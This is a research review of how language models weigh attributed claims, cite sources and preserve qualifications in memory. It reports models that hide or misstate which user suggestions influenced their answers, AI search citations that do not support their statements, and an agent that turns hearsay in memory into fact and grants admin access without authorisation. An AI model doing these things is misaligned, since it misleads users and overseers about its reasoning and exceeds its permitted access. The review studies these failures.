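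Steering Qwen3-8B towards low value along the value axis changed its stated confidence and also made it reconsider its approach to mathematics problems more often. This looks like a change in the model's estimate, since a change of tone alone shouldn't affect how it solves a problem. However, Jiang and colleagues detected reconsideration from phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually", which a hesitant style could also produce.

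A better test would measure what the model does as well as whether it hedges. Researchers could steer a model to write "I'm not sure" about the bridge and let it look up the date for a small penalty. If it hedges more but looks up the date no more often, the steering probably changed only its style. They could also show the model an archive page that confirms the date while holding the proposed confidence state at its earlier value. If the model normally drops its hedge after reading the page but keeps it when the state is held fixed, the state helps determine how the evidence changes the wording.

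## How models treat claims attributed to a source

Language models also have to interpret attributions that other people write. A user may tell a chatbot what their doctor said, or a web search may return an article that quotes an official. How much weight the model gives the claim could depend on the wording of the attribution, who the source is, or how often that source is right.

### What "said" leaves open and "knows" does not

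"Maria said that the bridge opened in 1932" can be true even if the bridge opened in 1934, but "Maria knows that the bridge opened in 1932" can't, because nobody can know something false. Linguists call "know" a factive verb, meaning that a speaker who uses it takes for granted that the claim after it is true. "Realize", "learn" and "remember" are usually factive too, while "say", "think" and "believe" are not. Like "say", "according to Maria" doesn't imply that the claim is true.

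Negating the sentences shows the difference between "know" and "say". "Maria doesn't know that the bridge opened in 1932" still presents the date as a fact, while "Maria didn't say that the bridge opened in 1932" leaves open whether the date is correct.

Someone who says "Maria knows the bridge opened in 1932" is vouching for the date as well as describing Maria, so a careful reader has to decide whether to trust that speaker about the bridge. The speaker can say "knows" and still be wrong about the date. But a reader who thinks there is an 80% chance that Maria knows the bridge opened in 1932 also has to think there is at least an 80% chance that it opened that year.

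With "Maria said", a reader can be certain that she said it and still doubt the date. How far her word should move them depends on how much more likely she would be to say "1932" if it were right than if it were wrong. Suppose the reader starts at 50%, and Maria would say "1932" with a probability of 90% if that were the right year and 30% if it weren't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

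(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

A man in the pub who would be just as likely to say "1932" either way should leave the reader at 50%.

People often assume that a reported claim is true. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites a 2019 test by Ross and Pavlick that used 1,500 sentence pairs and 137 verbs. Both the human participants and BERT, an early language model, tended to infer that the embedded claim was true. In conversation this is often reasonable, because a speaker who answers a question with "Maria said it opened in 1932" usually implies that they trust Maria. A model can therefore be right to believe a claim because someone reported it, as long as how strongly it believes the claim depends on the source.

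### Mixing up the report and the claim

Models often confuse whether a person heard a claim with whether the claim is true. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a user's statement, such as "I believe that X" or "I was told that X", followed by a question about whether the user believed X or had been told it. The right answer was always yes, whether X was true or false. They tried 18 such expressions, each with 500 true claims and 500 false ones.

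The models often answered wrongly when the claim was false. With "I believe", their average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones. The gap was 49 points with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember". The models also did worse on false claims after "I was told" and "I read online", although a person can read something false online. Only negative expressions closed or reversed the gap. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims.

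The result for "vaguely remember" is open to question because "remember" is usually factive. If X is false, a user can't strictly remember that X, so "no" is a defensible answer, though Nguyen and Salim count it as wrong. But the gap was almost as large for "I am certain", which isn't factive.

Nguyen and Salim's explanation is that the models check whether the claim is true instead of answering the question. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of responses mainly checked the claim. On false claims, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for expressions such as "I think", and from 33% to 62% for "I vaguely remember". Telling them to fact-check made them less accurate.

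The models can therefore often separate the report from the claim, but they don't always do so by default. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate their confusion, because the only options were "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could reply that the user did hear the claim but that it is false. Belem and colleagues found a similar confusion when they asked models how certain a speaker was.

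### Nineteen ways to express a falsehood

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether models accept a false claim, and whether that depends on how someone expresses it. They took trivia facts from PopQA, replaced the right answers with wrong ones, and wrote each of the 3,458 resulting falsehoods in 19 ways. This gave them 65,702 prompts. The 19 ways fall under four headings:

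| Dimension | Ways of expressing the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Plain statement, background assumption, supposition, counterfactual, other conditional, command, question | "Remember that London is the capital of France." |
| Evidentiality | Authority, belief report, hearsay | "According to Wikipedia, the capital of France is London." |
| Certainty | Strong, weak | "The capital of France might be London." |
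| Tone | Formal, informal, poetic, sarcastic, emotional, child-directed, social media | "London's totally France's capital, duh." |

The 18 models had 1 to 30 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Each family had models of three sizes, with a base and an instruction-tuned version of each. Du and colleagues used only facts that a model got right when it wasn't shown the false claim.

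After each false claim, they asked two yes-or-no questions in separate prompts and classified the pair of answers:

| "Is Paris the capital of France?" | "Is London the capital of France?" | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Follows the prompt |
| Yes | No | Follows the model's memory |
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| No | No | Neither |

A single question could have been misleading because some models tend to answer "no" whatever the question. From the pairs, Du and colleagues calculated a context-following rate:

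context-following rate = pairs that follow the prompt / (pairs that follow the prompt + pairs that follow memory)

If a model follows the prompt for 30 falsehoods, follows its memory for 50 and gives inconsistent answers for 20, its rate is 30/80, or 37.5%. The rate excludes the last 20, so it doesn't measure how often a claim made the model's answers inconsistent.

Du and colleagues then ranked the 19 ways of expressing a claim within each model and tested whether any had a higher or lower average rank than expected by chance. Commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority ranked significantly higher, and weakly worded claims ranked significantly lower. An expression can rank near the top even if it persuades a model less than half the time.

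The conference version of the paper is inconsistent about belief reports such as "My professor believes the capital of France is London". In the caption to their main figure, Du and colleagues group belief reports with weak claims as ineffective, but in the results text they list only weak claims as significantly low. In their July 2026 preprint, which uses slightly different data and 16 of the 18 models, they describe belief reports as significantly less persuasive in both the caption and the text. Hearsay ("I've heard that") isn't among the significant results in either version.

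A careful reader would want weak claims to rank low, since "might be London" doesn't assert that it is London. The same goes for belief reports such as "My professor believes". But "According to Wikipedia" also leaves open whether the claim is true, so factivity can't explain why appeals to authority did so well.

The named sources might explain the ranking that Du and colleagues found. In the preprint, the authorities are reputable bodies such as the United Nations and the British Library, while the people in the belief reports include a neighbour and a dentist. A model that gave more weight to institutions than to neighbours would produce the same ranking, even if it treated "according to" and "believes" alike.

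The sources that Du and colleagues list in the conference version are better matched. "A random guy on the street" appears in both groups, and each group also includes a professor and either the White House or the US president. Appeals to authority still ranked high, which suggests, though only tentatively, that "according to" may itself be persuasive. Neither version gives results for individual sources. Comparing "According to my dentist" with "My dentist believes" would test this directly.

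A model can also answer "yes" without accepting a claim. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", a model that says London is the capital may be going along with the supposition. After "According to Wikipedia", it may be answering a question about what Wikipedia says. Du and colleagues' method can't distinguish these cases from real persuasion.

Larger Gemma and Llama models followed false claims less than smaller ones did, perhaps because they recall facts better. Instruction-tuned models mostly followed false claims less than base models did, though Qwen3 8B was a clear exception. None of the models was among the most capable available in 2026, so newer systems may follow false claims less.

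### "Learned" and "someone said"

Du and colleagues studied claims that the models already had reason to reject. Attribution matters more when a reader doesn't know the answer, and Jhang tested models in that situation in October 2026. Each item describes an everyday scene, makes a statement about it and then adds a sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. In one of Jhang's examples, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a nearby water-splashing festival makes rain less likely.

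Jhang introduced the new sentence either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". Each model estimated how likely the statement was, from 0% to 100%. For each item, Jhang used one sentence that strengthened the statement and one that weakened it, and calculated:

movement = ½ × (estimate after the strengthening sentence − estimate after the weakening sentence)

If a model gives 80% after the strengthening sentence and 40% after the weakening one, its movement is 20 points. Jhang ran this test on 15 configurations of 13 models, two of which appear twice with different settings. With "learned", the average movement ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 points, always in the expected direction.

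"Someone said" reduced the movement in 13 of the 15 configurations, by between 2.0 and 8.9 points. The table gives seven of the 15, with the reduction also expressed as a share of the original movement:

| Model | Movement after "learned" | Reduction after "someone said" | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.4 | 7.1 | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% |
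| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% |
| Qwen3 8B (run locally) | 18.6 | 2.0 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 (not significant) | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 18.7 | −0.6 (not significant) | none |

Claims attributed to an anonymous "someone" therefore had most of the effect of claims presented as information the model had learned. Jhang had decided in advance that a reduction of less than 5 points would be too small to matter much, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed a clearly larger one.

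These figures may overstate the discount that models apply to hearsay. The experiment compares an anonymous report with "Here is something else you learned", which presents the sentence as true and as something the model now knows. It has no version in which the new sentence stands on its own. If models give extra weight to "learned", the discount relative to a bare statement could be smaller than the table suggests, or there could be none. A reader could also take "someone said" as part of the scene, as if a person in it were speaking, and so have other reasons to treat the sentence differently.

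The size of the movement also has no human benchmark, because the people who prepared the items recorded whether each sentence made the statement more or less likely, but not by how much. Under Bayes' rule, the right discount depends on how reliable the unnamed "someone" is. The prompt doesn't specify this, so losing 14% of the movement might be too little, too much or about right.

The discount also differed between strengthening and weakening sentences. For OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, adding "someone said" cut the average effect of strengthening sentences from 14.4 to 4.7 points but left the effect of weakening sentences almost unchanged. For GPT-6.1 Sol, most of the reduction came from weakening sentences. A reader who trusted anonymous reports somewhat less would probably discount both kinds of sentence.

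Adding "someone said" also made estimates move the wrong way more often in all seven configurations for which Jhang compares the rates. The share of estimates that did so rose from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo 2. Jhang concludes that reporting a claim affects the direction of the movement as well as reducing its size.

Random variation could explain much of this. The estimates before and after the new sentence came from separate runs, and when Jhang asked Qwen3 8B the same question twice, its answers differed by 9.6 points on average. If a report makes the true change in the estimate smaller, this variation will make more of the measured changes go in the wrong direction, even if the report itself never reverses the direction.

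Some individual changes are too large for that explanation. One item involved two college football players in a game, and the new sentence said that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B's estimate for the statement started at 80%, fell to 0% when the model had "learned" the players' age, and rose to 100% when "someone said" it. Jhang interprets this to mean that the model dismissed the report because it didn't fit with college football. That would be a sensible reason to ignore the report, but it doesn't explain why the estimate rose.

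### Whether models weigh a source's reliability

The only source in Jhang's experiment is an anonymous "someone", so it can't show whether models distinguish good sources from bad ones. Karakaş and Şimşek tested both models and people on the Turkish endings *-DI* and *-mIş*. When people completed sentences, they chose *-DI*, which goes with stronger commitment, 16 percentage points more often after trustworthy sources than after doubtful ones.

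The researchers gave ten models 200 sentences of the same kind, half with trustworthy sources and half with doubtful ones. They used three prompts. The first asked the model to fill in the missing word, the second asked for a word in the past tense, and the third offered a choice between the two endings. The table shows how many percentage points more often five of the models used *-DI* after trustworthy sources:

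| Model | Missing word | Past-tense word | Choice of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +9.6 | +13.4 | +12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Turkish version) | +6.9 | +2.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | +5.7 | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Novus 7B | +2.9 | −9.5 | +1.0 |
| Orbita | −14.0 | +18.1 | +7.0 |

People responded consistently to the source's trustworthiness, but most of the models didn't. Several models shifted in different directions depending on the prompt, and many answers to the first two prompts used neither ending. The main exception was Gemma 3 27B, which shifted in the same direction as people under all three prompts.

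The results from the third prompt are less discouraging than the researchers suggest. They counted *-DI* as correct after trustworthy sources and *-mIş* as correct after doubtful ones, and the best model scored 58%, not far above guessing. But people's completions would also score 58%, since people often used *-DI* after doubtful sources. No model's shift was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several models, but with only 100 sentences of each kind, the test could easily have missed a shift as large as the one people showed. The stronger evidence against the models is that their behaviour changed with the prompt. Choosing a verb ending is also a different task from deciding whether to believe a claim, so a model could do one well and the other badly.

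Two other studies from 2026, which Jhang summarizes, look more directly at which sources models believe. Schuster and colleagues gave models pairs of conflicting documents with labelled sources. The models favoured claims from institutions over claims from individuals and social media, but this preference reversed when a claim from a less credible source appeared several times. Repetition shouldn't have this effect unless each repetition adds independent evidence, because a careful reader learns little more when the same person repeats a claim.

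Ashkinaze and colleagues ran a large test of whether models can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. According to Jhang, the models did little better than chance and relied on a source's popularity about twice as much as on its reliability. The preference for institutions could therefore partly reflect their popularity. Well-known institutions are often reliable, so a model that responded only to popularity would make many of the same choices as one that considered reliability. Their choices would differ for a popular website with a poor record or an obscure archive with a good one.

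Researchers could use an invented source to separate the effect of reliability from that of fame. One prompt could say that a made-up local newspaper was right about 9 of the last 10 dates it reported, and a second prompt with the same wording could say it was right about only 5. Because the newspaper's name carries no reputation, a model that weighed reliability would give more credence to the next date when the record was better, while a model that responded only to the phrase "according to" would treat both cases alike.

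The best-supported finding is that the phrase used to attribute a claim affects how far models accept it, although the use of "learned" and the choice of sources make the size of the effect hard to measure. The identity of the source also matters, at least when an institution's claim conflicts with an individual's. There is much less evidence that models track how often a source is right. These findings apply to claims in a prompt, and fine-tuning a model on claims labelled as false could have different effects.

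## When models attribute their own statements to a source

Language models also attribute their own statements to sources. When a chatbot writes "According to the city's website, the bridge opened in 1932", a reader can separately ask whether the website gives that date, whether the chatbot's answer depended on the website, and whether the wording presents the date as correct or only reports it. The last question is limited to the wording because it is disputed whether a model can vouch for anything as a person does.

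The answers can differ, as these invented cases show:

| What happened | Website says 1932 | Answer depended on the website | Chatbot vouches for 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot looked up the date and gave it as its answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The chatbot knew the date from training and found the website afterwards | Yes | No | Yes |
| The chatbot read the website but added that the archive gives 1934 | Yes | Yes | No |
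| The chatbot misread "1934" as "1932" | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user suggested 1932, and the chatbot agreed and invented the source | No | No | Yes |

### Whether the source supports the claim

In 2021, Rashkin and colleagues proposed Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a standard for judging whether the evidence provided with a statement supports it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, name two requirements for a whole answer. Every factual claim needs a supporting reference (recall), and every reference must support the claim it accompanies (precision). An answer that makes ten claims and supports six of them has a recall of 60%. If it has eight references and six of them support their claims, its precision is 75%. Neither figure measures truth, since a claim copied faithfully from a mistaken page counts as supported.

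Early systems were unreliable at citing sources. In one study that Li and colleagues review, only 14% of the references ChatGPT suggested existed. In another, the cited sources fully supported just 51.5% of the text written by four AI search engines.

Results from September 2026 are not much better. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google and examined its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. They used a classifier to compare statements with the pages they cited. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and most of its errors were supported statements marked as unsupported. After correcting for these errors, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that cited them. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one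 case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

Good citations don't guarantee a correct answer. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Models that cite sources more often aren't necessarily more accurate either. In tests of news chatbots, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate.

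Support seems to matter more for individual claims. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) split answers from four chatbots into single claims and looked for support in the pages each chatbot had found. In ChatGPT's answers, claims backed by the citation right after them averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 2.84 for claims that no page supported.

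They also found that the citation right after a claim supported only 30% to 46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the chatbot had found but didn't cite. The chatbot may have taken those claims from the uncited pages or learned them in training, and comparing the text with the pages can't show which.

### Whether the answer depended on the source

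One way to find out whether a model used a piece of information is to remove it and see if the answer changes. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, did this mainly with users' suggestions, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." When a model gave the suggested answer, they compared it with four attempts at the same question without the suggestion:

- If at most one of the four attempts gave that answer, they counted the suggestion as influential.
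- If three or four did, they counted it as non-influential, because the model would probably have given the answer anyway.
- If exactly two did, they left the case out.

They also counted a suggestion as non-influential if the model didn't adopt it.

The prompt told the model to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer depended on, or "none". Ideally, a model would name the suggestion when it was influential and only then. Zhou and colleagues measured this with:

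balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model that always credits the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.5. Eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a set of 1,708 questions. These are five of them:

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
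|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Wrong suggestions changed these models' answers in at most 6% of cases on trivia and 12% on questions about common misconceptions. When a suggestion changed the answer, nine of the eleven models disclosed its influence less than a third of the time. GPT-5 mini did so more often, but it also credited most of the suggestions that had made no difference, so users could learn little from its credits.

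When a user asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a date and suggests 1932, the chatbot may agree only because of the suggestion. In that case, its agreement is no evidence that the date is right. The user can see that the two answers match but can't tell whether the chatbot would have said 1932 without the suggestion.

Training a model to acknowledge a suggestion's influence in its reasoning did not lead it to do so in its final answers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which the reasoning acknowledged a suggestion whenever the removal test had shown that it influenced the answer. The trained model's reasoning acknowledged 80% of influential suggestions and wrongly acknowledged 32% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Its final answers never credited a suggestion, so their balanced accuracy was 0.50.

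The training examples don't seem to be why the model kept ending with "none". When the researchers left the final line out of the training, the scores were almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.50. The untrained model had also failed to credit any influential suggestion, and learning to admit influence in its reasoning evidently didn't change that.

Their own method, CREDIT, trains the final line directly. They kept the model's reasoning and answer and replaced only the last line, writing either the source's name or "none" according to the removal test. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the three other small models they trained reached 0.85 to 0.90. When they shuffled the labels among the examples, Qwen3-8B scored only 0.50, so learning the format alone doesn't explain its improvement.

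A model could achieve much of this gain by crediting the user's suggestion whenever it matches the answer. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89, because a model that gives the user's wrong answer has usually taken it from the user. On a harder test, which uses only answers that match the suggestion, the rule does no better than chance. Qwen3-8B's score on that test rose from 0.49 to 0.77, which is better evidence that it learned something about whether its answers depend on the suggestion.

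The model's learning also depended partly on the kinds of information in its training. Training on four kinds, including retrieved passages and another AI's answers, also improved its disclosure when users claimed expertise, but hardly helped with notes in the system prompt. When the researchers trained it on user suggestions alone, its score for search-tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. All the trained models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the questions had short answers, so the method may work differently for a long report with many sources.

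A source can be worth citing even if the answer didn't depend on it. A chatbot that can give a bridge's opening date without looking it up should still link to an archive record so that the user can check the date. The citation is misleading only if the chatbot presents the record as the place it got the date.

### Reporting an error without making it

Attribution also lets a writer mention a false claim without vouching for it. Automatic checks can miss the difference, as Rodrigues (2026) found when rechecking earlier results (*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*). In those experiments, three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A planner might then write that the booking record lists Lisbon although the task specified Barcelona. That sentence is correct even though it mentions the wrong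 destination.

The original judge, a language model, flagged any statement incompatible with six facts about the trip. It flagged 28.9% of the statements in the average output when the agents exchanged no messages and 55.4% when each agent saw everything the others wrote. Rodrigues had interpreted an increase like this as errors spreading from one agent to another.

In the recheck, three models from different companies labelled each fact in 1,832 outputs as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. When agents shared messages, the rate at which they asserted wrong values as their own went from 12.5% to 10.4%, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The rate at which they only attributed wrong values to someone else rose from 14.8% to 36.9%. Counting only asserted values therefore turned an apparent increase of 26.5 percentage points in false statements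 into a change of −2.1 points. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, and none asserted it.

Rodrigues withdrew the claim about spreading errors, but the correction rests on a narrow sample of one software setup and 13 hand-written scenarios, and the main comparison has only 10 trials with shared messages. No human had checked the labels. The agents also had instructions to point out discrepancies, which encouraged the kind of reporting that the original judge miscounted. With Llama agents, 2 of 40 teammate outputs did assert the wrong destination, and later trials showed a small increase or a decrease depending on whether one judge or both had to label a value as asserted.

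Some outputs were hard to classify. One planner's own summary read "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)", which the judges counted as an attribution. But someone using that summary to book flights may still book Lisbon despite the words in brackets. Even so, counting every borderline output as an assertion raised the measured effect only to +0.4 points. For developers, the larger risk is training agents against a judge that can't distinguish reporting a claim from asserting it, which would discourage the agents from pointing out each other's mistakes.

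### How "X claims p" becomes "p"

Attributions can disappear when a model shortens a text. Suppose a chatbot reads "A local historian claims the bridge opened in 1932" and writes the note "Bridge opened 1932 (local historian, unconfirmed)". Later it compresses its notes to save space and keeps only "Bridge opened 1932". When a user asks about the date, it replies "The bridge opened in 1932", stating the historian's unconfirmed claim as its own.

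In a more dangerous case from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a user tells an AI agent that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", and the agent's memory system stores "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." An agent that reads this later gives Alice access she isn't entitled to.

The share of bad memory entries that drop a qualification depends on the material they are made from. Kwon found that 11 of 20 bad entries made from conversations containing hearsay had dropped a hedge, an attribution or some other qualification. Only 2 of 29 bad entries made from business email had done so, and the rest contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. The difference is better established than either rate, because Kwon wrote the conversations to contain hearsay and was the only person who labelled the email entries.

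Kwon notes that a news summary can reasonably drop "according to the AP". The summary's writer then takes responsibility for the claim, which is fair if the agency is reliable and nobody disputes the report. A memory entry needs its source more, because the agent that reads it later may have no other way to check.

In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (August 2026) tested whether a note's format affects what a model keeps when shortening it. Each of 60 claims appeared in two versions with the same information about its source and certainty. One version put that information in brackets after the claim, and the other on separate lines labelled "source" and "certainty". A model then had to compress eight notes into a total of 25 or 12 words. Another copy of the model, which hadn't seen the originals, judged whether the result stated the claim as fact, qualified it or left it out.

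Labelled lines preserved the qualification more often. Across both word limits, it survived in 30.3% of cases with labels and 14.4% with brackets for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 56.1% and 40.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before a second run with Haiku on 60 new claims, Kwon published a prediction and the rule for judging it, and the gap was again about 15 points. These are Haiku's results in the first experiment at the 25-word limit:

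| What happened to the claim | Labelled lines | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Stored with its qualification | 44% | 21% |
| Stored as plain fact | 11% | 28% |
| Left out | 45% | 52% |

Adding an irrelevant sentence to lengthen the bracketed note didn't help. Kwon compares the labels to the markers that some languages require speakers to use to show how they know something. A compressor can easily delete an optional word like "reportedly", but a compulsory field is harder to overlook.

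The labels worked badly when sources disagreed, perhaps because two conflicting sources had to share one field. Both models came from Anthropic, Kwon wrote all the claims, and the effect was small when the word limits were looser. Even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification more than half the time under these limits. A developer who needs the source later should therefore store it outside the text the model compresses.

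### Answers given within a framework

Writers sometimes leave an attribution unstated because the context makes it clear. If a user asks what the Death card means in tarot, a chatbot can reply "It stands for endings and change" without repeating "in tarot". The chatbot is vouching for a claim about what tarot readers believe, which a guide to the cards could prove wrong, but not for the card's power to predict anything. People likewise understand "The bishop moves diagonally" as a statement about chess.

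The tarot framework covers only questions about what the cards mean. If the user then asks "So will I lose my job?", answering "Yes, the card means an ending" predicts something about the user's life. If the user asks whether tarot works, the chatbot has to answer from the evidence, not from tarot.

One could require an explicit phrase such as "in tarot" in every such answer, mainly because answers often get separated from their questions. "Belladonna treats a high fever" describes what homeopaths teach when it appears in a conversation about homeopathy, but on its own it is medical advice, and belladonna is poisonous. Memory systems often drop even explicit qualifications, so they are unlikely to add a missing one. Automatic fact-checkers may also count the unqualified sentence as a false claim.

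But an explicit attribution can also mislead. "According to chemists, water contains hydrogen" suggests that somebody disagrees. Repeating "according to tarot" in every sentence adds no information and sounds like scepticism that the user didn't ask for.

It seems better to decide how to attribute a claim by asking what a reader might do after seeing that sentence alone. Few people would be harmed by reading that the Death card stands for change, so it's enough if the user's question, or one phrase at the start of the answer, shows that the claim comes from tarot. Someone who reads that belladonna is a remedy might swallow it, so the chatbot should name homeopathy in the same sentence as the claim and add that the evidence doesn't support the treatment.

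### "Some experts say"

When a chatbot writes "Some experts say the bridge opened in 1932," the source is too vague to check. The sentence is true if two experts say so, even if a hundred others disagree. Readers also can't tell whether the chatbot read an expert's work or guessed that some expert must hold this view.

A vague attribution is more useful if it explains the disagreement, as in "Engineers date the opening to 1932, when the first cars crossed, while historians date it to 1934, when the ceremony took place." This sentence doesn't name anyone, but it shows readers why there are two dates and what to look up. Bakhshi's study of essays counted "some studies suggest" as a genuine marker of uncertainty, which is fair only if the studies exist and the writer could name them.

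Phrases that attribute a claim to an unnamed source also differ in how much caution they produce, at least when other models read them. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models a false note about a person's access rights in different wordings. With the wording "rumor has it", four of the models never granted access that the person shouldn't have had. With "reportedly", most treated the claim like a plain statement of fact. A chatbot that writes "reportedly" to be careful may therefore not make a later reader any more careful.

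A user can test "some experts say" by asking which experts. If the chatbot names two and their publications support the date, the phrase referred to real evidence. The user has to look the publications up, because a model can invent references when asked for them. If the chatbot can't name anyone, "I'm not sure, but it may have opened in 1932" would have been more honest.

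## The case for a distinct trained mode

Adding "According to Wikipedia" to a prompt can change what a language model writes next. The model may just be responding to the phrase's meaning in context. The trained-mode hypothesis is that training has also tied the phrase to a separate way of producing text, so the phrase changes the output beyond what its meaning explains.

One way to look for such an excess is to compare the phrase with a rare paraphrase:

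excess = change after the familiar phrase − change after a paraphrase with the same meaning

Suppose a model gives "1932" a probability of 40% as the year the bridge opened. Adding "According to the city's website" raises this to 70%, while adding the paraphrase "going by what the city has put on its site" raises it to 68%. The original phrase adds only 2 points more than the paraphrase, so meaning explains nearly all of the change. If the paraphrase had raised the probability only to 45%, the difference would be 25 points. A researcher would then have to check that the model understood the paraphrase, since a misunderstanding could produce the same difference.

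### What the hypothesis predicts

| Prediction | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes sharply at the phrase | Follow the token probabilities and activations word by word | The change builds up gradually as clues about the source accumulate |
| Familiar wordings work better than rare paraphrases | Compare "according to" with unusual phrases that mean the same | All the wordings have about the same effect |
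| The purpose of the conversation matters little | Use the phrase once when proofreading the website and once when asking for the true date | The model reports the site in the first case and weighs its reliability in the second |
| Researchers can turn on an internal switch without the phrase | Steer the model's activations while it reads a plain question | No change to the activations reproduces the phrase's effect |

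An abrupt change in a model's output is weak evidence for a distinct trained mode, because "In French:" also causes one, and explaining that doesn't require a special mode. Steering is also weak evidence, since a direction in the activations could represent the ordinary idea that someone else made the claim. The paraphrase and purpose tests are more informative because they vary wording and meaning separately.

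The argument for a trained mode has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models learn to adjust their predictions to marks of a text's source.
2. In training text, attribution phrases accompany distinctive kinds of writing.
3. Adding an attribution phrase changes a model's output.
4. Therefore, attribution phrases select a mode.

### Web addresses as marks of source

The first premise has good support when developers mark sources consistently. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address before its text, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and trained the model to predict only the text. They left the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

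A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning after this training, compared with 55.7 after standard training on the same amount of text. Standard training needed 50% more text to reach 56.7.

The addresses could also steer the finished model. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after a trivia site's address and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address first made its output less toxic. Doing so also made the standard model's output less toxic, but the effect was smaller, and addresses chosen to suit each test raised that model's average score by only 0.1 points. Ordinary training therefore seems to link addresses to ways of writing less strongly.

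When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses in throughout training, the model's average score without them fell to 50.3. Some of its ability had come to depend on them, which looks very much like a mode.

But many of the addresses that raised scores were made up, such as "factquizmaster.com". A switch tied to particular addresses shouldn't respond to one that doesn't exist. The model probably used the words in the address to predict what such a site would contain, which is closer to interpreting a cue than to being triggered by it.

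Random strings in place of the addresses improved training just as much, with an average score of 56.7. So labels that show which documents belong together can improve training even when the labels themselves are meaningless. The comparison measured the model's general ability, though, not whether a random string could later steer it. The researchers ran each experiment only once and didn't study how later training as a chatbot would affect the results.

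### Random tags that came to mark reliability

A web address has associations of its own. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) avoided these by using tags made of random letters. They worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and a dataset of 4,000 famous people with six questions about each.

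The first stage of fine-tuning used questions in which most of the names were replaced with made-up aliases. Separate "definitions" linked aliases to people, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers in the training questions, while those with the other tag never did.

In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases but no questions about them. All the definitions were correct, whichever tag they carried. The model still answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 runs with different random tags and aliases.

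The researchers also varied how often the tags were right in the first stage. When each tag was right half the time, the model didn't distinguish between them. At 95%, the tag outweighed the evidence about individual aliases. The model absorbed a definition more if it had the reliable tag but contradicted the training answers than if it had the unreliable tag but matched them.

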